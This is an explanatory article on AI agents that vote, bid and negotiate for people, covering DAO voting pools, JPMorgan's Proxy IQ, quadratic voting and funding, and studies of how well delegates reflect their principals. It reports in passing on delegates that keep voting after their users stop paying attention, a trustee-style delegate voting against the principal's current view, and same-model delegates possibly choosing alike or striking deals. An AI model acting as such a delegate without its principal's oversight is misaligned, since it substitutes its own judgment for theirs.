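# AI agents that vote, bid and make deals for people in collective decisions

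## What AI delegates are and where they already vote

An AI delegate is an AI agent, usually a program built on a large language model, that a person (its principal) has authorised to act for them in a collective decision. The delegate might vote on a merger at a shareholder meeting, divide a budget among competing projects, or bargain with other people's delegates over the terms of a proposal. People have long delegated such decisions to other people. Shareholders appoint proxies, and citizens elect representatives who settle matters that most voters never read about. A delegate built on a language model can read a proposal, compare it with what its principal has said they want and submit a vote, and it is cheap enough to run that each voter could have a separate one.

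A ballot is what a voter submits to state a preference, such as a yes or no, a ranking or an allocation of points. A voting rule turns the ballots into a decision. Much of the early experience with AI delegates comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that control shared funds and rules through votes that a blockchain records and executes. Most DAOs give members votes in proportion to their holdings of a tradable governance token, so a member with 1,000 tokens has a thousand times the voting power of a member with one. Holders can usually vote directly or pass their voting power to someone else while keeping the tokens.

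### Advisers, delegates, mediators and simulations

An adviser recommends a vote, and the person casts it. Websites that match a visitor's answers to candidates already do a simple version of this. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a personal assistant that would advise on donations, candidates and ballot measures.

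An AI delegate casts its principal's ballot. The principal may be able to preview the vote or overrule it, but if they do nothing, the delegate still votes. An AI that only recommends votes is an adviser, though it is close to being a delegate if the person approves every recommendation without reading it.

A mediator drafts wording for people who take part themselves and will accept or reject the result. For instance, computer scientists working on "generative social choice" are developing systems that learn participants' views and, over several rounds, write proposals that a large majority would endorse. A mediator works for the group rather than representing any one participant.

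A simulation predicts how people would vote, but they haven't authorised it to vote for them. The distinction between a simulation and a delegate blurs when the predictions guide real votes, as *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes for mutual funds. People who own shares through a mutual fund normally leave the voting to the fund's manager, who knows little about their views. In the proposal, each investor i has a weight v_i, equal to their share of the money in the fund. A language model takes a description of the investor's preferences, x_i, and a proposal, p, and returns the probability π(x_i, p) that the investor would approve. The fund's estimated support is the sum of v_i × π(x_i, p) over all investors. Suppose three investors hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a fund and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Support is then 0.45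 + 0.12 + 0.04, or 61 per cent. The manager could vote 61 per cent of the fund's shares in favour, or vote all of them with the majority.

The model is the investors' delegate only if they signed up for the scheme and can correct it. Otherwise, the manager has estimated their opinions without asking them, even though the calculation is the same. The same problem applies to the suggestion in AI Frontiers that AI proxies could represent children, animals and future generations in policymaking. Such proxies might improve decisions, but animals and people not yet born cannot appoint or dismiss them.

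Political theorists also distinguish a delegate, who follows instructions, from a trustee, who follows their own judgment of what is good for the people they represent. Fulay and colleagues describe their AI representatives as delegates in this sense. They also hope that better models will vote as an investor would with far more time and knowledge. Such a system would be acting as a trustee, since it would sometimes vote differently from how the investor would have voted that day.

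### The argument from attention

The main argument for AI delegates is that people have more votes than they have time to cast well. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, give the standard reasoning for proof-of-stake blockchains, where a person's influence depends on the tokens they commit. Studying a proposal takes effort, and one token holder's vote will probably not change the result, so even a holder who cares about the outcome has little reason to study it.

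The same problem appears in different institutions. Companies put hundreds of shareholder proposals to a vote each year. In a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard that let retail investors choose a voting policy from a menu, 2 per cent of those eligible opted in, according to Fulay and colleagues. Nonpartisan guides to ballot initiatives in public elections often run to several dense pages per question. According to figures Shreves collected in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, average turnout in most DAOs is below 10 to 20 per cent, which makes a hostile takeover cheaper.

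Vanguard's figure is a problem for supporters of AI delegates as well as for defenders of the present system. Choosing a policy once takes far less work than reading proposals, yet almost nobody did it. An AI delegate that people have to set up and instruct could go unused for the same reason.

The most informative trial took place in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. According to L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the DAO, the DAO delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens in September 2024 to a voting pool run by a platform called Event Horizon, for one year. The pool was based on the idea that small holders abstain because they have too few tokens to affect the result. By Event Horizon's count, only about 280 of Arbitrum's more than 3,000 voters voted with at least 1,000 ARB, then worth about $500. Anyone could join the pool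 for free and get far more voting power than their own tokens gave them. By the middle of the trial, each member had about 43,000 ARB of voting power.

For six months the pool drew only 10 to 15 voters per proposal, though its founders had expected a few thousand. After several dozen calls with users, they concluded that they had raised the reward for voting without reducing the effort it took. According to Event Horizon, a diligent voter would read dozens of forum comments on half a dozen or more proposals, follow working groups in chat channels, sit through hours of video calls, vote in a preliminary poll known as a temperature check, and then vote again on the blockchain. The platform replaced this with a conversation of under two minutes, which it used to build an agent that voted for the user from then on. Within two weeks it counted about 150 voters.

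That jump fits the attention argument, since the count rose when voting took less effort but had not risen when the stakes were raised. However, the two counts measure different things. The original 10 to 15 were people who turned up for a particular proposal, while the 150 were agents, which keep voting until their users intervene, even if those users have forgotten about them. Shreves, who puts the later figure at 80 to 90 AI votes per proposal, objects for this reason that the measure improved while human participation did not.

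Event Horizon replied that human voting has no value in itself. It argued that a thousand agents that match their users' wishes 95 per cent of the time would represent the membership better than ten people voting for themselves. This is reasonable if the agents are that accurate and their errors cancel out. The platform had not measured the agents' accuracy or checked whether their errors cancelled out when it made the argument, and its mid-term report used 90 per cent instead of 95.

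Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a more cautious arrangement in February 2026. In another post that month, reported by ForkLog, he argued that many attractive mechanisms fail in practice because people have limited attention and decision-making ability. His examples included combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid on bundles of related goods, and quadratic voting, in which a voter spends v squared credits to cast v votes on an issue. He argued that language models remove that limit.

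According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, Buterin objected to human delegates in DAOs because holders who hand over their voting power lose any continuing influence, and power gathers in a small group. He would instead give each person a "personal governance agent", a private language model trained on that person's writing and stated values. The agent would infer the person's position and vote on routine matters, but refer a decision back when the stakes were high or the person's view was unclear. Separate "public conversation agents" would act as mediators, summarising debates and finding shared positions without exposing private data.

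Event Horizon's users could preview and override a vote, but only on their own initiative, whereas Buterin's agent would ask its principal. AI Frontiers had published a similar procedure a few months earlier, in which the proxy guesses an answer, checks it with the voter, and learns from its mistakes how often it needs to ask. Both procedures depend on the agent recognising which questions it is likely to get wrong. Each question also takes some of the attention that the delegate was supposed to save.

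Some critics doubt that saving people's attention is the right goal. One view, which AI Frontiers traces to Aristotle, is that people form political preferences by arguing and taking part, rather than already having them ready for a machine to read. On this view, people who let AI delegates argue for them may end up with weaker convictions for the delegates to represent.

Some evidence also suggests that active members want to vote for themselves. House of Stake, the governing body of the NEAR blockchain, found that by March 2026 only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked up tokens for voting power had delegated it to another address. It concluded that holders who lock up tokens tend to seek direct influence. But these holders are the most engaged members, and AI delegates are meant for the less engaged ones.

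### Systems in use in late 2026

The AI system with the most money behind it appears to be an adviser. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis, which research company ballots and recommend how to vote, with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) described this as the first such move by a major asset manager and reported that the arm manages more than $7 trillion for clients. The shares affected are worth less than that, because the change covers only voting at US companies and some of the money is invested elsewhere.

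CNBC's *JPMorgan’s Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors* reported on an internal JPMorgan memo describing Proxy IQ, a tool that gathers and analyses data from 3,000 annual meetings. Private Banker International wrote that it would "help manage and analyse" voting. Neither account describes the software deciding or submitting votes by itself. A note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026), dates the tool's use from the 2026 proxy season, when most US companies hold their annual meetings. Proxy IQ informs one institution's vote, whereas Fulay and colleagues had in mind a separate voice for each client.

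Event Horizon's agents cast votes, but with much less power than they once had. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, Arbitrum's delegates together held about 320 million ARB in March 2025. The pool's 7 million was roughly 2 per cent of that, which made it the DAO's nineteenth-largest delegate. After someone used fake identities to vote in the pool, Event Horizon tried to calm worries about the pool's size by pointing to an existing veto held by the DAO's own token custodians. It also offered to abstain from contested votes that the pool was likely to decide, so the agents' votes would not have changed any outcomes.

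In May 2025 L2BEAT asked the DAO to reconsider the pool's voting power. L2BEAT had supported the pool as a way to bring in more people but had not seen that happen, and it pointed out that nobody had approved the switch to AI voting. It still thought the switch was a good approach and wanted the experiment to continue with too few votes to swing a decision. Members chose to cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB, about 0.03 per cent of the delegated total, and the custodians began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. One voter in the thread objected that the DAO had set no clear targets at the start, which made success or failure hard to judge.

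Shreves writes that the initiative effectively ended when the delegation lapsed around September 2025. However, Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows the pool still voting in an Arbitrum council election between 27 November and 3 December 2025, with 385 votes inside the pool. Its standing in Arbitrum since then is unclear. Event Horizon claims to have mobilised more than $500 million of voting power on about 700 proposals across nine DAOs, and it now votes entirely through agents.

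The DeGov Agent also casts votes, but many principals share it. DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025) says that each DAO on the company's platform has one such agent, which appears first in the list of delegates. Members assign voting power to it, and it votes before the deadline according to an agreed strategy. It resembles a human delegate with a public platform more than Buterin's personal model. DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* lists two places where the agent operates: the DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, and Lazy Summer Protocol, a crypto investment service. The agent bases its decisions on the proposal, members' comments and poll sentiment. Using poll sentiment may lead it to vote with whichever side is already ahead. DeGov gives no figure for the agent's voting power, and it is uncertain whether the agent is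 still voting in late 2026.

NEAR has planned for AI delegates but has no confirmed deployment. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three overlapping phases: agents would first support human decisions, then stand in for them, then coordinate them. It scheduled a "Delegate Agent" for the first quarter of 2026, but the plan for NEAR's House of Stake for April to December 2026 does not mention one. That plan also paused the formal role for endorsed human delegates, partly because some had built up substantial voting power but hardly voted. House of Stake is still active. EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026) reported that a proposal to cut the issuance of new tokens won 99.96 per cent support from its voters in November.

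Money, as well as legitimacy, has been an obstacle for this kind of software. x23.ai, whose AI tools summarised proposals across 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025. Tally, which provided voting infrastructure to Arbitrum and more than 500 other projects, closed in March 2026. Shreves attributes the failures largely to the difficulty of charging for tools that are useful because everyone can use them.

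Some developers are trying to standardise how agents decide together. ERC-8436, the Agent Collective Decision Framework, entered Ethereum's standards repository as a draft on 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026). It sets out voting procedures and appeals for groups that may include AI agents, people and contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain. Two registries would hold a group's policies, the issues before it, the ballots and the results. The framework itself would not give advice, vote or carry out decisions, so a contract that relied on a recorded result would have to enforce it. The draft is still open for discussion, and Ethereum has not adopted it as a standard.

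## How quadratic voting and quadratic funding work and what they assume

Quadratic voting (QV) lets people show how much they care about a decision as well as which side they are on. Voters buy votes, and v votes cost v squared, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Quadratic funding (QF) applies related mathematics to donations, so a project with many small donors draws more from a matching fund than a project with one large donor. Both rules require people to put numbers on their preferences, while an ordinary ballot needs only a yes or a no. Buterin hopes language models will take on this kind of extra work.

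### Why the price is a square

Suppose that winning a yes-or-no decision is worth u dollars to a voter, and that each vote they buy raises their side's chance of winning by p. Economists call p the voter's pivotality. Buying v votes brings an expected benefit of p × u × v and costs v², so the voter chooses v to maximise

p × u × v − v².

One more vote adds p × u to the expected benefit and about 2v to the cost, since 2v is the slope of v². The voter stops buying when the two are equal, at v = p × u / 2. If p is the same for everyone, a person who cares ten times as much buys ten times as many votes. Counting the votes then adds up how much everyone cares, so the side with more at stake wins.

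For example, suppose nine residents vote on a new road. Six would each gain $10 from it and three would each lose $40. Under one person, one vote, the road passes by 6 to 3, although it does $120 of harm for $60 of benefit. If the residents buy votes instead, with p equal to 0.1, each supporter buys 0.1 × 10 / 2, or half a vote, for 25 cents. (The theory allows fractions of a vote.) Each opponent buys two votes for $4. The road now loses by 6 votes to 3. In the standard version, the organisers share each voter's payment among the other voters. This doesn't affect how many votes people buy, because nobody's refund depends on their own ballot.

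Under other pricing rules, people would not buy votes in proportion to how much they care. With a flat price per vote, anyone for whom p × u exceeded the price would keep buying, and everyone else would buy nothing. If v votes cost v cubed, a resident who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes, and the vote on the road would be a tie. Lalley and Weyl (2014) give the general reason in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, which is that only a quadratic function has a slope that rises in a straight line.

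They also show that p is not the same for everyone, so the argument above is only a rule of thumb. Their proof that QV works is harder. It assumes N voters whose values come independently from one distribution, which everyone knows, though each voter knows only their own value. Lalley and Weyl prove that in equilibrium, where no voter could do better by changing their own vote, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as N grows.

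The difficult case is an electorate that leans one way, say in favour. An extreme opponent may then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. In equilibrium, supporters buy enough votes to make this expensive, so only the most extreme opponents would try it. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. QV therefore rarely goes badly wrong in a large electorate, but the theorem is less reassuring for a DAO where a dozen people vote.

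### Paying with money and paying with credits

When votes cost money, u measures what a person would pay, so a rich person with a mild preference may outvote a poor person with a strong one. The usual remedy is to give everyone the same budget of voice credits, which they can spend only on votes across several issues. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by requiring that the squares of a voter's votes add up to no more than a budget B. Unspent credits are worth nothing, so the voter's utility no longer includes payments.

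That changes the calculation. A voter who pays in money weighs each vote against everything else the money could buy. A voter with credits weighs it only against votes on other issues, and has no reason to leave any credits unspent. If p is the same on every issue, the best ballot divides the votes in proportion to the voter's values. On issue k it casts

v_k = √B × u_k / √(u_1² + u_2² + …).

Every ballot then has the same overall size, whether the voter cares passionately about the issues or hardly at all.

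Suppose each of the nine residents has 100 credits. If the road is the only issue, everyone spends all their credits on ten votes and the road passes by 60 to 30, as it would under majority rule. Now suppose the ballot also includes a park worth $40 to each of the road's six supporters and nothing to its three opponents, while everyone's opinion of the road stays the same. The supporters cast about 2.4 votes each for the road and 9.7 for the park, while the opponents cast all ten of theirs against the road, which loses by 30 to about 15. If the park is worth only $2.50 to each supporter, they cast 9.7 votes each for the road and it passes by 58 to 30.

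With fixed credits, the side with more at stake is therefore no longer guaranteed to win. The credits a voter spends on an issue show how much they care about it compared with the other issues on the ballot, but are a poor measure of how much they care compared with other voters. Spending is comparable between voters only if everyone has about the same amount at stake overall.

Georgescu and colleagues are more optimistic about large electorates. They point out that when votes cost money, each person spends less as the electorate grows, so eventually even a small budget would be enough. They conclude that the results for money carry over to credits. However, voters who pay in money limit their spending because they want to keep the money, and under the definition Georgescu and colleagues use, nobody gains by keeping credits.

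Georgescu and colleagues prove that, with or without a budget, an intense minority can still beat a majority, and adding a near-copy of an existing option does not change the winner if people leave their other votes alone. They also prove that a voter can sometimes gain by placing another option above their true favourite, so neither version is strategy-proof. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

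### How quadratic funding multiplies small donations

QV needs a list of decisions to vote on. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, wanted a rule for cases where anyone can propose a project at any time, such as open-source software that people can use without paying. Under their rule, a project that receives donations c_1, c_2 and so on ends up with total funding of

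F = (√c_1 + √c_2 + …)².

A matching pool pays the difference between F and the donations themselves.

One donor who gives $100 produces F = (√100)² = $100, and the pool pays nothing. A hundred donors who give $1 each produce F = 100² = $10,000. They also give $100 in total, so the pool pays the other $9,900. Multiplying out the square shows that each pair of donors i and j earns the project a match of 2 × √(c_i × c_j). The hundred donors form 4,950 pairs, each worth $2. One more $1 donor would form 100 new pairs and draw another $200 from the pool.

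The match is large because donations alone fall far short of the ideal. A project should be funded until the last dollar brings one dollar of total benefit, counting everyone who gains from it. Without a match, people give only until their last dollar brings them a dollar of personal benefit. If 100 people benefit equally, that last dollar is worth $100 to the group, so giving stops much too early.

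QF meets this condition. Write S for the sum of the square roots of the donations, so that F = S². A small increase in c_i raises F by S / √c_i for each extra dollar. Let m_i be what one more dollar of project funding is worth to donor i, who gives until

m_i × S / √c_i = 1, which means m_i = √c_i / S.

The m_i of all donors add up to S / S, or 1, which is the ideal condition. When one of 100 equal donors gives slightly more, the project's funding rises by about 100 times the extra amount, which makes up for that donor receiving only a hundredth of the benefit.

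This derivation treats the money in the pool as free. If the donors pay for the pool through taxes and take that into account, Buterin and colleagues acknowledge, the exact result fails and projects receive too little. A philanthropist could pay instead, but no philanthropist has unlimited money. For that case they propose a budget-limited version with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

F = α × (√c_1 + √c_2 + …)² + (1 − α) × (c_1 + c_2 + …).

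Each project keeps all its donations, and the pool pays a fraction α of the full match. With α = 0.1, the project with 100 donors of $1 receives $1,090, of which the pool pays $990. The project with one donor of $100 still receives $100. The organisers set α so that the payments use up the pool. However, people stop giving while another dollar would still be worth about 1/α dollars to the group, or $10 here. That is a large shortfall, but if thousands of people benefit, it is much smaller than it would be with no match.

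Such low values of α are realistic. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that uses QF to fund software for the Ethereum ecosystem. The rounds lasted more than two weeks, but in the main categories the full match exceeded the available pool in less than four days. Pasquini estimates that the full match was about 10 to 20 times the pool, which corresponds to an α of 0.05 to 0.1. Sponsors raised the pool by 25 per cent midway through one round, but this barely affected the ratio, because the full match grows with the square of the number of donors.

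Pasquini found that a limited matching pool underfunds projects by different factors, depending on how evenly each project's donors give. The differences grow as the pool shrinks relative to the full match. Buterin and colleagues had argued that the factor would be the same for every project, so a limited pool would still be divided about as well as possible.

Pasquini's proposed remedy, in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), is to pay projects only from the pool, in proportion to their values of F, and to keep the donations for the next round. If two projects had an F of $10,000 and $2,500 and the pool held $1,000, they would receive $800 and $200. Donors would in effect pay to influence how the pool is divided, and that influence would become more expensive as donations came in. Pasquini shows that this tends to even out the benefit of the last dollar across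 projects, provided that donors know one another's preferences. If they don't, some will pay more than they add to the funding of the project they support.

### What the rules assume about voters

These results depend on several premises about the people taking part, and AI delegates affect every one of them.

**One identity per person.** Buterin and colleagues assume that the organisers can identify participants and tell them apart. This is essential because the cost is the square of the number of votes, so four votes cost 16 credits from one account but only 4 credits when split across four accounts. According to Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting*, organisers rely on checks such as government ID, proof of personhood or membership rolls. AI delegation weakens this assumption because one person can run any number of agents. Standards such as ERC-8004, which Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe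 in *Toward Web 4.0*, give each agent an identity on the blockchain, but that alone does not show that each agent represents a different person.

**Independent choices.** Both mechanisms assume that people decide separately, taking what others do as given. Buterin and colleagues find it paradoxical that QF is meant to help communities fund what they share, but is safe only if their members cannot already coordinate closely outside the system. People who coordinated perfectly would fund their projects properly without a match, and with one they could drain the pool. Similar choices increase the cost of matching even if nobody has planned them. Pasquini proves that, for given donor budgets, the full match is largest when all donors divide their money in the same proportions, and zero when each donor backs a different project. AI delegation weakens the assumption of independence because delegates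 can make deals easily, and delegates built on the same model may choose alike without any deal.

**Known preferences.** The derivation of QV assumes that voters know u, including its size. A voter who pays in money and overestimates u by a factor of three buys three times as many votes as they should and pays nine times as much. An AI delegate could make this assumption more realistic by working out what an obscure proposal would mean for its principal. But the ballot would then depend on the delegate's estimate of u, and a delegate that always picked the right side could still misjudge how strongly its principal felt.

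**Similar beliefs about p.** Goodman and Porter (2021) point out in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* that the case for QV assumes that voters share the same knowledge of how likely any of them is to be decisive. In the version of the road example where votes cost money, suppose the three opponents believe p is 0.04 while the supporters believe it is 0.1. The opponents now buy 0.8 votes each, 2.4 in total, and lose to the supporters' 3.

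It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) examined cases in which voters are unsure how opinion is divided. People on the side expected to lose tend to treat their own view as a sign that others may share it, so they think the contest is closer than their opponents do and buy relatively more votes. The resulting loss never exceeded 5 per cent in his examples, on a scale where 100 per cent would mean getting every decision wrong. These results are approximations, and Weyl's confidence in them ranges from about 75 to 90 per cent. AI delegation would strengthen this premise if all delegates used the same public forecast of how close a vote was, but weaken it if only some of them could forecast well.

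**Equal information.** The derivations assume that voters want different things but that each understands how the proposal would affect them. AI delegation would make this assumption more realistic if everyone had equally good analysis, and less realistic if some people had much better delegates than others.

### When some voters know more than others

Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025), in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, study how QV performs when voters are unequally informed. They compare it with linear voting, in which every vote costs the same, much as it does for someone who buys governance tokens. In their model, the voters share the goal of choosing the better of two options, but some are more likely than others to recognise it. A group of lenders deciding whether to accept a risky asset as collateral might be in this position.

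In the two-voter case, suppose Ana is right 90 per cent of the time and Ben 60 per cent, and that a good decision is worth 10 to each of them. Ben has bought one vote and Ana none, so Ben decides alone. Ana would need two votes to overrule him, because a tie counts as a failure in the main model. Raising the chance of a good decision by 30 percentage points is worth 3 to her. Two votes cost 2 under linear voting, so she would buy them, but they cost 4 under QV, so Ben, the less-informed voter, still decides. The outcomes differ in this way whenever Ana's gain from overruling Ben is between 2 and 4.

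QV does not always lead to this outcome. If Ana votes first and Ben abstains, neither has a reason to change under either rule. But QV allows a bad equilibrium that linear voting rules out, and Benhaim and colleagues show that this can still happen when ties go to the status quo or are decided by a coin toss. They do not claim that linear voting is better in general, since the best rule depends on who has the most at stake and who knows the most. Weyl had earlier given an example in which voters had both private and shared interests, and QV used their information where one person, one vote failed to.

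With three voters, neither QV nor linear voting can beat one person, one vote unless the best-informed voter is more accurate than a majority vote of the three. If the voters are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time, so it would be better to let the best-informed voter decide. If they are right 70, 65 and 65 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 74 per cent of the time, so the best-informed voter should not decide alone.

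Ana's advantage could come from a better delegate instead of her own expertise. If she and Ben want the same thing, QV discourages her delegate from using what it knows, and both lose. The group could switch to another voting rule, but it may be easier for her delegate to publish its analysis so that Ben's delegate can use it too. But if they want different things, her delegate has a reason to keep its analysis private. The rising price of votes then protects Ben by limiting how much influence she can gain from her better information.

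Some evidence suggests that differences between delegates matter and that people overlook them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on Claude models traded goods on behalf of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part with a budget of $100 each. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and people with weaker agents did not realise they were losing out. This was a small experiment at one company, and haggling over second-hand goods is different from voting.

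In a vote, though, a weak delegate could be even harder to notice. The principal would see how the credits were spent and which side won, but not what a better delegate would have done. Fixed credits don't solve this problem, because when p differs between issues, the most effective ballot puts more votes where the result is close. A delegate that forecasts well therefore gets more influence from each credit, and two principals with identical views and 100 credits each could have quite different effects on the results.

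## Whether a delegate's ballot matches what its principal wants

There are at least three ways to judge whether a delegate has represented its principal, and a delegate can pass one and fail the others. One is to check whether it cast the ballot the principal would have cast. Another is to check whether the group reached the decision it would have reached if the principals had voted for themselves. A third is to show the principal the ballot, give them time and information to think about it, and ask whether they endorse it.

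Suppose five residents are voting on whether to close their street to cars, and without delegates the closure would pass by 3 votes to 2. If one supporter's delegate votes no and the other four vote as their principals would, the delegates are 80 per cent accurate, but the closure fails. If one delegate on each side votes the wrong way, accuracy drops to 60 per cent, but the closure passes. Now suppose all five delegates vote as their principals would, but one supporter has not noticed that the closure would cut off their garage. After reading the plan, that resident would not endorse their ballot, and if they changed it, the closure would fail.

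### Predicting individual votes

In 2026, a class at Stanford's business school tested whether AI agents would vote the way their individual principals had. According to *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which the instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, the thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what their answers were for. They later trained agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly by letting Claude interview them about how they would vote and why. The software added each student's interview answers to their agent's instructions, without retraining the model. The agents then voted on the same ten proposals.

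On average, the agents' votes matched their students' answers 62 per cent of the time. The class compared this with the 50 per cent expected from a coin flip, but a tougher comparison would be an agent that ignored its student and always voted with the majority of the class. If 70 per cent of students agreed on a typical proposal, that agent would be right 70 per cent of the time. Asking the students the same questions a week later would also help, since no agent could be expected to match their answers more often than they repeated them.

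Two agents matched their students on all ten proposals, probably not by luck, though this is less certain than the class's estimate suggests. The class put the odds at about 1 in 4,600, assuming the agents were flipping coins. If each agent instead had a 62 per cent chance of matching its student on each proposal, it would match on all ten about 0.8 per cent of the time, and the odds of at least two of thirty agents doing so would be about 1 in 40.

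The two students had trained their agents differently. One answered about twenty questions, noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, and asked it for ten quick questions she would find hard. The other answered only a handful and then told Claude to challenge his answers. Both methods made the agent look for information it did not yet have, which may explain their success, although one student per method is very little evidence.

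A much larger test produced a much higher figure, but its agent had no principal. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on GPT-4o mini on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. It considered the proposal, the forum discussion, similar past proposals and the votes so far, and chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter who had taken part in at least five votes.

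Most of these votes were lopsided, with an average of 94 per cent of the voting power behind the winning option. If 90 out of 100 proposals pass, a program that always votes yes will match 90 of the results without reading any proposals. The agent's uneven record fits this concern. In votes with two options, it matched 99.1 per cent of results when the proposal called for a change, but only 63.7 per cent when it did not. In the 156 contested votes, where the winning option had at most 60 per cent of the voting power, the agent matched 54.2 per cent of results.

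The agent still matched 91.7 per cent of results when Capponi and colleagues withheld the running tally and the discussion, so it was not simply copying the tally. They conclude that it could be a viable substitute for an average voter. However, a voter who disagrees with a quarter of the results may still be representing their own views accurately. If that voter regularly opposes new spending, an agent that nearly always sides with the majority would be a poor delegate for them. For the same reason, the 95 per cent accuracy that Event Horizon hopes for would mean little in a DAO where almost everything passes, unless the agents could also identify the proposals that their users would reject.

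### Reproducing the group's decision

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define good representation by its effect on the group. They argue that requiring an agent to copy a person's behaviour exactly is too strict, because two people can phrase the same objection differently without affecting the decision. This requirement can also be too lenient, because small differences may build up over several rounds of discussion.

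They instead compare what happens when people take part themselves with what happens when representatives replace some or all of them. Call the decision procedure τ, and let g measure how much each participant benefits from an outcome. The gap is

| E[g | people, τ] − E[g | representatives, τ] |,

where E stands for the average over the outcomes that the procedure might produce. The representatives are equivalent to the people if this gap is zero for every procedure and every measure of benefit under consideration. A representative can then word things however it likes, as long as that doesn't change how well the participants do.

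Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models on the critiques of 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462. The models replaced only the critiques, so the mediator still had everyone's original opinion.

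The estimated benefit of the final statement fell significantly when models without this training wrote the critiques, but fell little or not at all when trained models wrote them. In one discussion of a wealth tax, a participant had accepted the tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. The smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well, while the larger one repeated the warning.

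The mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, so replacing one person's critique made little difference even when the model was poor. A delegate could therefore score well simply because the mediator would have disregarded its principal's critique anyway. The estimates of benefit came from another model's predictions of how far each participant would agree with a statement. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the firmest basis for judging a representative. They built their representatives to simulate decisions and do not advocate using them in place of people.

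The accuracy of individual vote predictions appears to be only weakly linked to the quality of the group results. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) studied 14 online consultations in which most participants had voted on only a few of the proposals. They hid some votes, had several kinds of model predict them, and checked the overall picture the predictions produced. Accuracy on individual votes explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether proposals kept plausible approval rates, and the most accurate model ranked fifth on that measure.

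In their illustration, a model predicts 75 per cent of the hidden votes correctly, but its errors are concentrated on one popular proposal, whose approval falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Giving the models more of each person's votes made them more accurate but largely didn't change how plausible the approval rates were. These were predictions rather than votes by authorised delegates, but delegates' errors would add up in the same way, and would cancel out only if they fell about equally on both sides.

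### Standing in for absent voters

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects to fund with public money. Turnout is usually low. In the Swiss city of Aarau, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted, or about 12 per cent, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). Researchers have therefore tried using AI to represent residents who don't vote.

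*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with 180 students choosing among 24 projects in Zurich. The order of the list and the type of ballot affected the models' choices, which were less varied than the students'. Adding a description of each student's priorities reduced some of these biases. Those models are long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to current ones, but later studies still give a model a personal profile and a real ballot.

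Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, compared AI choices with people's using more than 50,000 simulated voters and data from Aarau and three US national elections. They measured consistency by checking whether the AI and the person ranked each pair of options in the same order. Individual consistency was 84.5 per cent in the US elections, which offered two choices. It was 28 per cent in a hypothetical vote on projects in Aarau, and under 6 per cent in the real vote there, which had many more projects.

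The group outcomes matched much better, with consistency averaging 69.9 per cent under two rules designed to represent voters proportionally. One of them, the method of equal shares, splits the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. Even with 80 per cent of voters missing, 84 per cent of the winning projects stayed the same. The rule therefore accounts for much of the match between the AI and human outcomes, and a good group result does not show that the AI knew what individual residents wanted.

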